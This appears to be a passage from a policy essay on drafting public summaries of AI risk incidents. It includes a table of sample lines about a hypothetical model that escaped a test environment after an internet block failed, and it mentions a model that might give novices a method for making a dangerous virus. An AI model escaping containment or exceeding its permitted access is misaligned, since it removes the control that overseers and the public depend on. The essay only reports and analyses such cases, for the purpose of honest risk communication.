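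| The previous model did not escape in 400 runs. One escape is too few to show that the new model is more dangerous. | Prevents a chance difference from looking like a trend |
| Example Labs had promised to block internet access during this test. The block failed. | Allows anger at a broken promise |
| Example Labs stopped the test on March 4. The evaluator will check its repairs by March 20. | Prevents helplessness, and gives reporters a date to follow up |
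| Harbour Supplies will contact affected customers by March 10. Nobody else needs to do anything about this incident. | Allows useful action without inventing tasks for everyone else |
| This summary omits a software flaw that attackers could use. State officials have the details. The omission does not change the findings. | Prevents suspicion about the gap without helping an attacker |
| An independent evaluator wrote this summary from Example Labs' records. Its fee does not depend on the findings. | Prevents readers from dismissing the report as advertising, and lets them judge the source |
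| The next update will appear on April 2, even if there is nothing new. | Allows people to become less worried, or more so, as evidence arrives |

The draft has weaknesses that a reader test might reveal. The phrase "Nobody was hurt" could become the headline and make a serious loss of control seem trivial. Readers can't use the range in the third row to predict how often the agent would escape if it had more internet access. Many may also be reassured by a range that starts near zero, even though it mostly reflects how little the evaluator knows.

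Most of the lines report facts about Example Labs' own conduct, so a legislature could probably require them. The judgment that one escape is too few to show a difference is an interpretation, so it would be safer for the evaluator or the state to publish it under its own name than for the law to make the company state it.

### Calm is the wrong target

The strongest objection to all of these rules is that officials could use them to hide danger. An agency worried about panic might prefer mild words, long review periods and comforting comparisons, and companies would have little reason to complain. The public would then see measured, accurate summaries while the danger grew.

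Climate science provides a precedent. Jackson and colleagues note that the IPCC's need for consensus has left it open to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and that it has historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. An official body for AI risk would face commercial as well as political pressure.

A form should make people's beliefs fit the evidence, even if that makes them afraid. Form B in the example above failed even though its readers were the calmest. A regulator who tests forms should therefore include some truly alarming results and reject any form whose readers hardly react to them. The test would have to be public, and outsiders would have to choose some of the results. Otherwise the regulator could pick only results that made its form look good.

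This reply is weaker when nobody knows how likely a harm is, because an official could call any level of concern excessive. In that case the summary should give the range of expert opinion and the reasons for it, rather than a single figure in the middle. Testers can still check whether readers understood what happened. If a model had given several novices a workable method for making a dangerous virus, an accurate summary ought to frighten people, and the author should report that finding in the first line.
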